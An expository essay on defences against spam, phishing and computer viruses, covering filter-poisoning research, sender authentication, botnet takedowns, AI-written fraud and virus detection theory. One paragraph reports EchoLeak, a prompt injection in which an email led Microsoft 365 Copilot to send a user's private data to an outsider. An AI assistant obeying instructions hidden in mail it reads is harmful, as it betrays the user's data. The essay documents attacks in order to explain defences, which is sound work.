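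The test of the focused attack used 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets and a filter trained on 5,000 messages, half of them spam. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. When the attacker sent only 100 messages and had a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of words in the attack messages rise much more than the scores of other words fall. Twenty targets are too few for precise percentages, but they are enough to show that an attacker doesn't need to know the whole message.

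### Two defences and what they cost

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new message, and compares how well the two versions classify 50 others. It repeats the test with five random samples and rejects the new message if including it harms classification too much.

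In the trial, training the small filter on any dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages it classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for any ordinary spam message. A cut-off between these figures caught all the attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The method needed extra computing because each new message required several rounds of training.

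RONI could not detect the focused attack. The attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, so the harm may not show up in a test on old mail. RONI also needs clean mail to start with. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) explains that if the attack messages are already in the original training set, the defender would have to consider an enormous number of ways to divide it into clean and poisoned mail.

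The second defence keeps the attack messages but adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam should still tend to score higher. The defender trains the filter on half of the mail, scores the other half, and picks the thresholds that best separate spam from legitimate mail.

With these thresholds, the filter never marked a legitimate message as spam, however large the attack, and it marked only a moderate number as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages were just 1% of the mail. Users would have had to separate their legitimate mail from the spam themselves.

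### Why few spammers tried to ruin filters

Two years before that experiment, Graham-Cumming had reviewed the evidence for "Bayesian poisoning", a term he used both for adding words to evade a filter and for corrupting its training. He noticed that opinions matched commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect.

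Graham-Cumming also tested a new attack, meant to get spam delivered by weakening the evidence against it. If the attacker sends a flood of messages that each contain one random string of eight letters, every real spam word appears in a smaller share of all spam messages, so its spam probability falls. He tried this on a filter that automatically retrained on its own classifications. Lowering the share of spam caught from 99.80% to just under 97% took 341,700 extra messages, or about 3,400 for each of the 101 spam messages that got through. Deleting rare words from the filter's records would have stopped the attack.

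He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The dictionary attack later weakened the case for calling poisoning impractical, because the attack needed only 101 messages.

Even so, spammers do not seem to have used the attack. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer and co-author of the 2004 experiment, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the new results. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) said he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the intervening four years. He suggested adopting RONI, and perhaps limiting how many words a filter learns from each message. If the limit were the length of an ordinary email, the attacker would need about 30,000 messages instead of 101 to repeat the same words as often.

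Mason's experience is good evidence that dictionary attacks were not common, since a SpamAssassin developer would probably have noticed them. It is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because those might involve a few hundred messages to one victim, who may never find out that an email is missing.

Spammers have little to gain from making a filter useless. If victims turned the filter off and saw more spam, as Nelson and colleagues suggested they would, all spammers would benefit, but only the attacker would have to spend resources on the attack. Until then, the filter would also be more likely to block the attacker's own advertisements.

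Stern and colleagues compared the spammers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player does better by defecting. Their attack would require all the most active spammers to add common words to their mail, but any spammer who stopped would get more messages through than the others. The researchers also expected the attack to work slowly on existing filters, which had already learned from plenty of clean mail.

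A focused attack offers a clearer reward, such as winning a contract. But the attacker needs to know roughly what the message they want blocked will say, and the filter must retrain before that message arrives.

### False "not spam" reports

Spammers had a stronger motive to corrupt training data when doing so helped their own mail. Webmail users can mark a message in the spam folder as "not spam", and providers learn from these reports. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google combined the reports with automatic verdicts to calculate each sender's reputation. Google also used the reports to train new filtering rules. Many users rarely looked in their spam folders, so honest "not spam" reports were scarce, and a spammer with enough accounts could supply a large share of the reports about a campaign.

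In 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others for allegedly doing this to Hotmail. According to Microsoft's account in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. The complaint, as reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, alleged that they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. One of Mizhen's associates then allegedly cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that the messages were not spam, and Microsoft unblocked them.

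If the allegations are true, the false reports fooled Microsoft's staff as well as its software. But a Microsoft (2010) blog post about the case said that not many spammers would put in as much time and effort as this scheme required.

Automation made false reports easier to submit. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers were using bots to control stolen webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes let the spammers' servers send mail for longer before the provider blocked them. In four months of voting data from one large provider, the paper's detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that may have taken part, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

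Gmail faced similar attacks. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figure for how much extra spam reached inboxes. The repeated attempts suggest that spammers thought the method was worth trying but do not show that it worked.

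### Limiting what one account can teach a filter

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying much of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give less weight to each further report from the same user. If successive reports had weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, a single account could never have more influence than two full reports, however many it sent.

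He also recommends two checks before a retrained filter goes into use. The provider can run the old and new filters on the same mail and look for unexpected differences. It can also keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal mail, which every new filter must classify correctly. These checks can reveal poisoning even if nobody has identified the accounts responsible, but they could miss a change that affects only a few messages.

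The provider can also choose which messages users vote on. *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a Microsoft patent by Rounthwaite, Goodman and colleagues (2007), describes choosing users and messages at random and limiting how often each person votes. The sample includes mail that the current filter would have blocked. To find dishonest voters, the provider trains a filter on other people's votes and checks whether a suspect often disagrees with it. The provider can also ask the suspect about messages whose correct label is already known. Polling only paying customers would make fake voters more expensive.

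Limits on each account are weaker if accounts are easy to create. *BotGraph*, a system that looked for suspicious connections between accounts, searched two months of Hotmail logs covering over 500 million users and found more than 26 million accounts that bots had created. If those accounts had voted as often as everyone else, they would have cast about 5% of the votes.

Providers can therefore make accounts earn their influence. In the system proposed by Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, users gain trust when their spam reports agree with those of other trusted users. Trust can rise only once in each time period, which stops a new account from becoming influential overnight. The system groups nearly identical messages and adds up the trust of the trusted users who reported them:

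spam score = trust of reporter 1 + trust of reporter 2 + …

If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the whole group as spam. In simulations by Zheleva and colleagues, the system could keep the damage within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts. The simulated attackers followed a simple model, so real ones might do better.

### Why poisoning was stronger in experiments than in mail

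The dictionary attack had unusually favourable conditions. One learned filter made the whole decision, its training set was small, and a single message could teach it 90,000 words. Gmail, according to Bursztein, combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so corrupting one classifier would not necessarily get spam through. Large providers also have far more training mail. If a provider trained on 10 million messages and accepted only one from each account, an attacker would need 100,000 accounts to control 1% of the training mail.

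Poisoning with messages of ordinary length can have much less effect. *SpamDam* (2024) tested a text-message spam detector that learns from spam reports posted on social networks. The attack added harmless messages labeled as spam to the training data. At the poisoning rates the study considered practical, the share of spam caught fell by at most 1.60%, and the false positive rate hardly changed. The detector used a different kind of model from SpamBayes, so message length may not be the only reason the effect was smaller.

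Poisoning is also slower and less certain to work than evasion. A spammer who finds a good disguise can use it the same day, while a poisoner has to wait for the filter to retrain and gains nothing if the provider notices the damage and keeps the old version. In the Hotmail and Gmail cases, the spammers who took that risk were trying to get their own mail delivered. A dictionary attack achieves that only if the victim stops using the filter.

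## Why most spam stopped reaching inboxes

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. In December 2006 a *New York Times* headline reported that spam had doubled. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article on the economics of spam, quotes both but judges that Gates was right by one standard, because the amount of spam in people's inboxes had stayed tolerable. Spam had grown from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by early 2007, but only a small fraction of it reached users.

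Filters that checked wording helped, but spammers could easily add innocent words to a message to get past them. Providers came to rely more on signals that are harder for spammers to change, such as which computer sent the message and how thousands of other people reacted to it.

### Judging the sender

Every computer that delivers email has an IP address, a number that identifies it on the internet. A spammer can easily invent a sender's name but not an IP address, because the receiving server has to send replies to that address during delivery. A blocklist is a shared list of IP addresses that have recently sent spam. When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server checks its IP address against the list and can refuse the connection before any of the message arrives. Blocklist operators use trap accounts to help find spam senders. Nobody uses these accounts, so they should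 receive no legitimate mail.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how quickly one blocklist reacted to Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge. Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. About three-quarters of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. Half of the others were listed within an hour and a half.

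Spammers found ways around the lists. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented botnets, which gave them a large supply of unlisted addresses. At least one botnet operator charged only $3 a month per computer. Kanich and colleagues thought blocklists had driven the growth of large botnets. The lists also blocked some legitimate senders who had inherited a listed address or shared one with a spammer.

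A reputation system replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. For each address and domain (the part of an email address after the @), the provider tracks how much mail it sends, how often recipients report that mail as spam, and how much of it goes to accounts that don't exist. The provider is more lenient with senders that have a long, clean record. A new sender has no record, so the provider can limit how much mail it accepts from that sender until the first recipients have reacted.

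Large providers have an advantage because they pool reports from many people. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 reports a spam message (an invented figure). If a spammer sends a million messages to one provider, the first 20,000 will produce about 20 reports. That may be enough for the provider to block the other 980,000. A spammer who sends only 20 messages will probably not be reported.

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail from 20 people and did not update it for many months. By 2007 more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers were labelling a message every day, which let the company retrain its filters as new campaigns arrived.

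### Checking where a message comes from

Spammers benefit from impersonating senders with good reputations, and this was originally easy because any server could put any address in the "From" line of an email. Three standards now make such forgery harder.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain such as bank.example publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The list is stored in the domain name system, the public directory that computers use to look up internet names. The receiving server takes the return address it was given during delivery, looks up the list for that domain, and checks whether the sending server is on it. But readers don't normally see the return address, which can differ from the one in the From line.

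DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a digital signature. The sending server computes a short fingerprint of the message, signs it with a secret key and names the domain whose owner takes responsibility for the message. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the directory to verify the signature. If the signature is valid, the domain's owner accepted responsibility for the message and nobody changed the signed parts on the way. The signing domain can also differ from the one in the From line.

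DMARC, the third standard, connects these checks to the sender address that people see. A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy to ask receiving servers to either deliver messages that fail, send them to the spam folder or refuse them.

Suppose a fraudster who owns scam.example sends a message that appears to come from bank.example. The message can pass SPF and DKIM for scam.example, but it fails DMARC because neither result matches bank.example. If the bank's policy is to refuse such messages, the customer never sees it. The fraudster can still register bank-security.example, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check.

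Authentication therefore shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether its owner is honest. When Microsoft released SenderID, a relative of SPF, in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. Authentication helps filters because they can judge each domain by its own reputation. The fraudster has to build a reputation for any new domain, because it is harder to forge mail from the bank's trusted one.

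These standards were optional for years, but since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to use all three. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail and keep their rate of spam reports below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft began requiring authentication from large senders to Outlook.com in May 2025.

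### What a spam campaign earned

To find out how much spam earned, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm in 2008. They ran eight infected machines that Storm used to relay orders to the computers sending its spam. They changed the links in some of those orders, so that spam Storm would have sent anyway advertised their own copy of an online pharmacy. The copy took no payments, and the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale. The table shows the results over 26 days.

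| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The Storm botnet sent about 12 million messages for each sale. More than three-quarters of the messages never reached a content filter, because the address did not exist or the server refused the connection.

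The researchers also added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Of every 100,000 pharmacy messages sent to each provider's accounts, about 7 reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, which they had set to be slightly more lenient than usual, let through 131 per 100,000. These figures cover a single campaign, but they are valuable because outsiders measured them.

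Most of the 10,522 visits probably came from people who used mail systems with weaker filters than Gmail's or who clicked on links in their spam folders. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of the recipients would have had to visit the site to produce that many visits. Kanich and colleagues also found many small domains that appeared to have no effective protection.

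The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Spam-for-hire services charged around $80 per million, so a pharmacy that hired one would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves and paying little more than the cost of maintaining the botnet. They estimated that they had seen 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day. The estimate is rough because it is based on 28 sales, and they warned against applying it to other campaigns.

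### Why better filters can lead to more spam

Despite such small returns, *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* argues that better filters lead spammers to send more. In its account, spammers compete for recipients' limited attention. A filter blocks most of a spammer's messages, but it blocks competitors' messages too. Any message that gets through reaches a less cluttered inbox, where the recipient is more likely to notice it, so each delivered message is worth more. Since anyone can start sending spam cheaply, new spammers join in until the extra profit is gone.

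The article compares this to overfishing, in which each boat keeps its own catch but depletes the stock that all the boats share. The doubling of spam in 2006 fits the prediction but does not confirm it, because botnets were also making spam cheaper to send at the time. Content filters also increased volume more directly, because spammers had to send more messages to reach the same number of people.

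The article recommends reducing the volume of spam by raising spammers' costs. It proposes setting up large numbers of fake email accounts that would answer spam automatically, so spammers would have to pay to work out which replies came from real customers. It also objects that spammers can find out for free which messages a public filter blocks, while defenders spend heavily on the filter.

A doubling of spam hardly matters to users if the filter catches the extra messages. Providers still have to pay for more servers and bandwidth, and users of poorly filtered mail systems receive more spam.

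### Cutting off servers and payments

Defenders have also tried to stop spam before anyone sends it. On 11 November 2008, the internet providers of McColo, a Californian hosting company, disconnected it. McColo's servers had controlled several of the largest botnets, whose infected computers then stopped receiving instructions. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. When McColo briefly regained a connection through another network, the botnets began sending spam again.

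Reports of how far spam fell after the McColo shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suggested that the lower figures came from mail systems that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers to see whether the missing spam had been hard or easy to block. According to Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), spam fell there too, but not all customers noticed the same drop, and some detection methods worked less well afterwards. The shutdown had removed a lot of spam that those methods were good at catching.

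The McColo shutdown reduced spam only temporarily. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but total volume had already returned to its earlier level. Botnet operators could rent servers elsewhere.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for something spammers would find harder to replace. By then most spammers worked on commission for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They traced the domains and servers behind the shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money.

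Researchers obtained bank details for 76 test purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. This figure assumes that all the shops in an affiliate programme used the same bank, as nearly all of the test purchases suggested.

Domains and servers were concentrated too, with one Russian company registering almost 40% of the advertised domains. But spammers could buy a new domain for less than $1 and choose from thousands of hosting companies. A new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

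Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse payments for certain types of goods to the banks that handled spammers' sales. Investigators could identify a new bank with a few test purchases, faster than an affiliate programme could open another account. The researchers called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community", though they expected political obstacles.

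The programmes also had limited room to absorb losses. In a talk on the spam business, Savage (2013), a co-author of both this study and *Spamalytics*, put profit at 16.3% of revenue. About 10% of affiliates brought in 80% of the revenue, so losing a few of them could badly hurt a programme.

More recent shutdowns have targeted services that rent out tools for sending phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other private data. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted one called Tycoon2FA. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), phishing linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June. No single replacement of similar size had appeared by then, so the effect lasted longer than McColo's. But even 15.1 million messages would be less than 1% of the phishing emails Microsoft detects in a month.

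Two more operations followed that autumn. Action against EvilTokens, a phishing service that had hit 12,000 accounts, led to two arrests (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*). In October Microsoft acted against YAM Store, a marketplace for phishing kits and stolen cloud accounts (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages*). It is too early to know whether either operation will have a lasting effect.

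### What the providers' figures leave out

Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026), an article based on an interview with a Google vice-president. Microsoft reported detecting 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026, or about 84 million a day. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

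Email providers' counts of blocked messages show that they stop a great deal of phishing, but not what share of it they stop. Two providers could each report blocking 100 million messages when one missed 100,000 and the other missed 10 million. A rise in the count could mean that the filter has improved or that criminals are sending more. Outsiders can't work out the share caught, because only the provider sees all the mail, and even the provider learns of a missed message only if someone reports it or a later check finds it.

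Neither figure includes legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocked. Data from Validity, a company that helps businesses get their marketing mail delivered, gives a rough indication of those losses. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes in Validity's data fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. This is not a false positive rate, since many recipients would be glad to lose some of that marketing. But the drop suggests that senders who follow the law can lose a lot of mail when a provider changes its filtering. The same website reported in November that Outlook.com was bouncing mail from domains without DMARC, which could include small organisations that had never set it up.

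Defenders are clearly ahead on bulk spam, judging by the share caught and how usable inboxes are. The best evidence on the share caught is the *Spamalytics* test from 2008, and a newer test would be useful. The defenders' success is less clear when measured by spammers' costs, because filtering made pharmacy spam unprofitable for senders who paid the going rate for delivery but not for those with their own botnet. Bulk senders also still try old tricks. *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign that disguised its financial vocabulary and sent up to 2.37 million emails each weekday, though that figure doesn't show how many arrived.

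### Email written by AI

Many spammers already use language models to write their messages. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security firm Barracuda, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss, colleague or supplier. Both estimates depend on software that recognises AI-written text and sometimes gets it wrong. They also cover only messages that Barracuda caught, so they can't show whether AI helps spam get through.

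Microsoft and the security firm Proofpoint disagree about whether AI makes fraud harder to detect, and both sell products that they present as the answer. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) argued that attackers who use AI often leave new traces that a detector can look for. Proofpoint warned that AI-written fraud lacks many of the familiar warning signs, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Both could be right, since a model can correct a fraudster's clumsy English and still produce text or code with recognisable patterns.

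Sellers of criminal software make bolder claims. Security Boulevard's *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats* (2025) describes a kit advertised that year with a promise of guaranteed delivery to Gmail and Outlook inboxes. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Huntress that attacks through EvilTokens grew almost fifteenfold in a year, after the service began using AI to personalise each message. A young service can grow that quickly from a small base even without AI.

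In November 2026 the security firm Varonis described TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and uses AI chatbots to rewrite the blocked ones until they get through (Udinmwen, 2026, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*). The kit also removes patterns typical of machine-written text, which would weaken the kind of detection Microsoft described. The report gives no measured delivery rate.

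TheMailer automates the kind of search that Lowd and Meek studied. A language model can change the whole message instead of adding words to it, so it will probably need fewer test messages. But rewriting a message doesn't improve its sender's reputation. A bulk campaign would still attract user reports, and the provider could group the campaign's messages by their links and senders even if no two had the same text.

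Some emails now target the recipient's AI assistant, which may follow instructions hidden in a message as if they came from its user. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's email and files. A single message could cause the assistant to send private data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. These attacks are hard to filter because ordinary mail is also full of instructions, such as requests to forward a file. Users also report few of these attacks because they may never read the messages.

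### Why targeted fraud is harder to stop

Most defences against bulk spam depend on volume. Pooled reports work because many people receive the same campaign, and blocklists work because a spamming computer soon sends mail to a trap account. A fraudster who writes to a few people at one company may trigger neither defence. In one study of phishing emails that employees reported, most of the emails belonged to small campaigns, about which automated systems had little data.

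A fraudster can also take over a real account and use its good reputation. The campaign in Microsoft's 2025 analysis came from a small business's hacked account, so its messages would have passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks.

A message may contain almost nothing for a filter to judge. Between April and June 2026, Microsoft found that about 90% of first messages in business email compromise were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?". These messages don't have the link that Graham expected filters to judge, and the request for money comes only after the recipient replies.

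Automation now lets fraudsters send such messages in bulk. On 1 June 2026 one campaign reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft. Some of the emails impersonated chief executives and asked payroll staff to send the executive's salary to a new bank account. The messages passed SPF and DKIM checks because the fraudster had set up the sending domain correctly. Microsoft also described a campaign of a million emails impersonating chief executives, as reported in The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026).

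Campaigns this large attract reports, which should make them easier to stop than a handful of messages. Messages from smaller campaigns may also be easier to link than they seem. *Behind the cloak* (2026), a doctoral thesis, found that targeted phishing emails reported by users often belonged to long campaigns that changed gradually. A defender who links those emails can regain some of the benefit of pooled reports.

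But fraudsters can profit despite much better filters than pharmacy spammers can, because each success is worth much more. As an invented example, suppose one of the 67,000 recipients in June had redirected one salary payment of $3,000. The campaign would have earned about $45,000 per million messages, compared with about $8 for Storm's pharmacy campaign. Even if a new filter had blocked 99% of the messages and cut the earnings in proportion, it would still have earned over 50 times as much per million messages sent as Storm's.

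Fraudsters can also leave email altogether. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft was seeing nearly ten times as many malicious calls a week on Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, as in mid-2025. Nobody outside the providers knows what share of targeted fraud gets through, so it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders are ahead by that measure. Judged by what attackers can earn, defenders have achieved much less against targeted fraud than against bulk spam. Some of the best protection doesn't involve filtering. A payroll office that phones employees before changing their bank details can stop a salary fraud even if every fraudulent message reaches the inbox.

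## Viruses that rewrite themselves and the scanners built to catch them

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs first, infects more files and then usually lets the original program run. Early viruses were easier to recognise than spam because every copy was identical. Virus writers then found ways to make each copy look different, and antivirus companies had to look for something that stayed the same across copies.

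Nachenberg (1997), of the antivirus company Symantec, described the early stages of this contest in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*. Around 1990 only a handful of PC viruses existed, and many people thought they were an urban myth. By November 1996 there were more than 10,000.

### Searching for a signature

The first scanners searched files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that appear in every copy of a virus and, ideally, in no other program. An analyst chose each signature after studying a copy of the virus, and the antivirus company added it to the scanner's list.

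Short signatures can match innocent files by chance. Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*, pointed out that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files would probably contain any given sequence of four bytes. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte sequences, and the disk has about 18 billion places where one could start. Each byte added to a signature makes a chance match in random data 256 times less likely.

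Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was slow on early PCs, so scanners took shortcuts. Because most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, a scanner could limit its search to less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners started at the first instruction the computer would run and followed any jumps from there.

### Hiding the virus behind a decryptor

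Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles it when the program runs. Most such viruses used a different key for each infection. In Nachenberg's example, moving each letter of "VIRUS" forward by one gives "WJSVT" and moving each by two gives "XKTWU", so a search for "VIRUS" finds neither.

The decryptor has to stay readable so the computer can run it. Scanners therefore searched for the decryptor, which usually contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. These short signatures caused more false positives, so scanners tried to undo the encryption, which was often simple, and checked the virus's body before raising an alarm.

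Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor. Mark Washburn's 1260 virus did this in 1990 by reordering instructions and adding others that had no effect. Around 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that produced a new decryptor for each infection. Other virus writers could attach it to their own viruses without knowing how to build such a component. Viruses like these are polymorphic, meaning their stored form changes with each copy while their behaviour stays the same.

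According to Nachenberg, some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors. Antivirus companies at first wrote a special detection program for each engine. Writing one could take an analyst months, and the programs slowed scanning and sometimes mistook legitimate code for a decryptor.

### Running the program in a simulated computer

By the mid-1990s, several companies had a more general solution. The decryptor varied, but it always had to restore the same body before the virus could do anything. The scanner could therefore run a suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it could do no damage, and search the simulated memory at intervals for ordinary signatures. If the file contained a known polymorphic virus, the decryptor would unscramble the body and the scanner would recognise it.

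With emulation, an analyst could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while writing an elaborate mutation engine often took weeks or months. Nachenberg concluded that the polymorphic virus battle was "under control", although the wider war was far from won. He worked for a company that sold the solution, but the difference in time gives good reason to think that defenders had gained the advantage.

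The main difficulty was deciding when to stop the simulation. Running each program for five minutes would expose almost all polymorphic viruses, but a PC with 2,000 programs would need nearly a week for one scan. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could evade it by first running a longer series of instructions that did nothing. Since most users' files were clean, longer simulations would spend nearly all the extra time on uninfected programs.

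A program may also behave differently in an emulator than on a real PC. Nachenberg's example is a virus that uses instructions specific to an older processor, so it would fail in an emulator that imitates a newer processor but still infect older PCs. Emulating every program on about 20 types of processor would solve the problem but make the scanner too slow to use.

Other programs look for signs of a simulation and do nothing suspicious if they find any. *Eureka*, a paper on recovering the hidden code of malware, lists emulator and virtual machine detection among the evasions that recovery tools face. Defenders can make the simulation more realistic, but this usually takes more computing.

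### Viruses that rewrite their whole code

Emulation exposes a polymorphic virus because the body underneath never changes. A metamorphic virus has no constant body because it rewrites all its code each time it spreads. It reorders instructions, adds and removes unnecessary ones, and replaces some with equivalents. For example, a program can double a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying it by two. Spinellis names W32/Simile as a metamorphic virus that could be very difficult to identify.

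Some metamorphic viruses also mixed their code into the middle of the infected program, which defeated scanners that started from the program's first instruction. But rewriting a program without breaking it is difficult. Random changes would usually crash the infected program and alert the user, so the virus has to carry carefully designed code that makes only safe changes.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

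Years before polymorphic viruses appeared, Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can identify every virus without error. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and then derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that a detector *D* can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program *P* that contains *D* and uses it to examine *P* itself.
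3. If *D* answers "virus", *P* stops without infecting anything. If *D* answers "not a virus", *P* infects other programs.
4. The answer "virus" is therefore wrong, because *P* never spreads. The answer "not a virus" is also wrong, because *P* does spread.
5. *D* is wrong about *P* whichever answer it gives, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

A detector that never finishes avoids a wrong answer, but it is still not perfect. Cohen argued that judging programs by their behaviour cannot be perfect either, for a related reason. His definition of a virus includes a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that produces a new version of itself. Whether the compiler does harm depends on the code it receives, so judging the compiler means judging that code, which is the original problem.

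*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes an exception to Cohen's view that defenders could still detect any particular virus once they knew about it. The virus has a slot that holds another program. Before spreading, the virus runs that program on itself and stops if the program returns "true". Otherwise it spreads and puts a randomly generated program in the new copy's slot.

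For any detector someone might write, one possible version of the virus has that detector in its slot and behaves like Cohen's *P*, so the detector is wrong about it. Cohen had shown that every detector gets some virus wrong, and Chess and White showed that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong, even if defenders have a copy and understand it completely. This holds even if the detector is allowed to confuse this virus with other viruses.

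Spinellis proved that an easier task, reliably recognising the mutated forms of a known virus of limited length, is NP-complete. His proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Spinellis's virus carries a formula, a counter and a yes-or-no flag that starts at "no". Each generation tests one combination of values for the formula's variables, sets the flag to "yes" if the formula is true, and advances the counter. For example, the formula "*A* or *B*, and not *A*" has four possible combinations and is true only when *A* is false and *B* is true, so the flag is "yes" after four generations. If no combination made a formula true, the flag would stay at "no".

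To decide whether a program with a final "yes" is a descendant of this virus, a detector must work out whether the formula has a solution. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. A fast and perfectly reliable detector could therefore solve any satisfiability problem quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

### Why virus writers did not win

These proofs show that a detector must make errors or be slow in some cases, but not that those cases matter to users. Chess and White pointed out that nobody would object if a scanner flagged a program like *P* that stops without infecting anything. Every scanner of the time would have produced false positives on an enormous number of possible programs, almost none of which any user would ever have. Chess and White thought a scanner could probably detect their own virus well enough for practical purposes.

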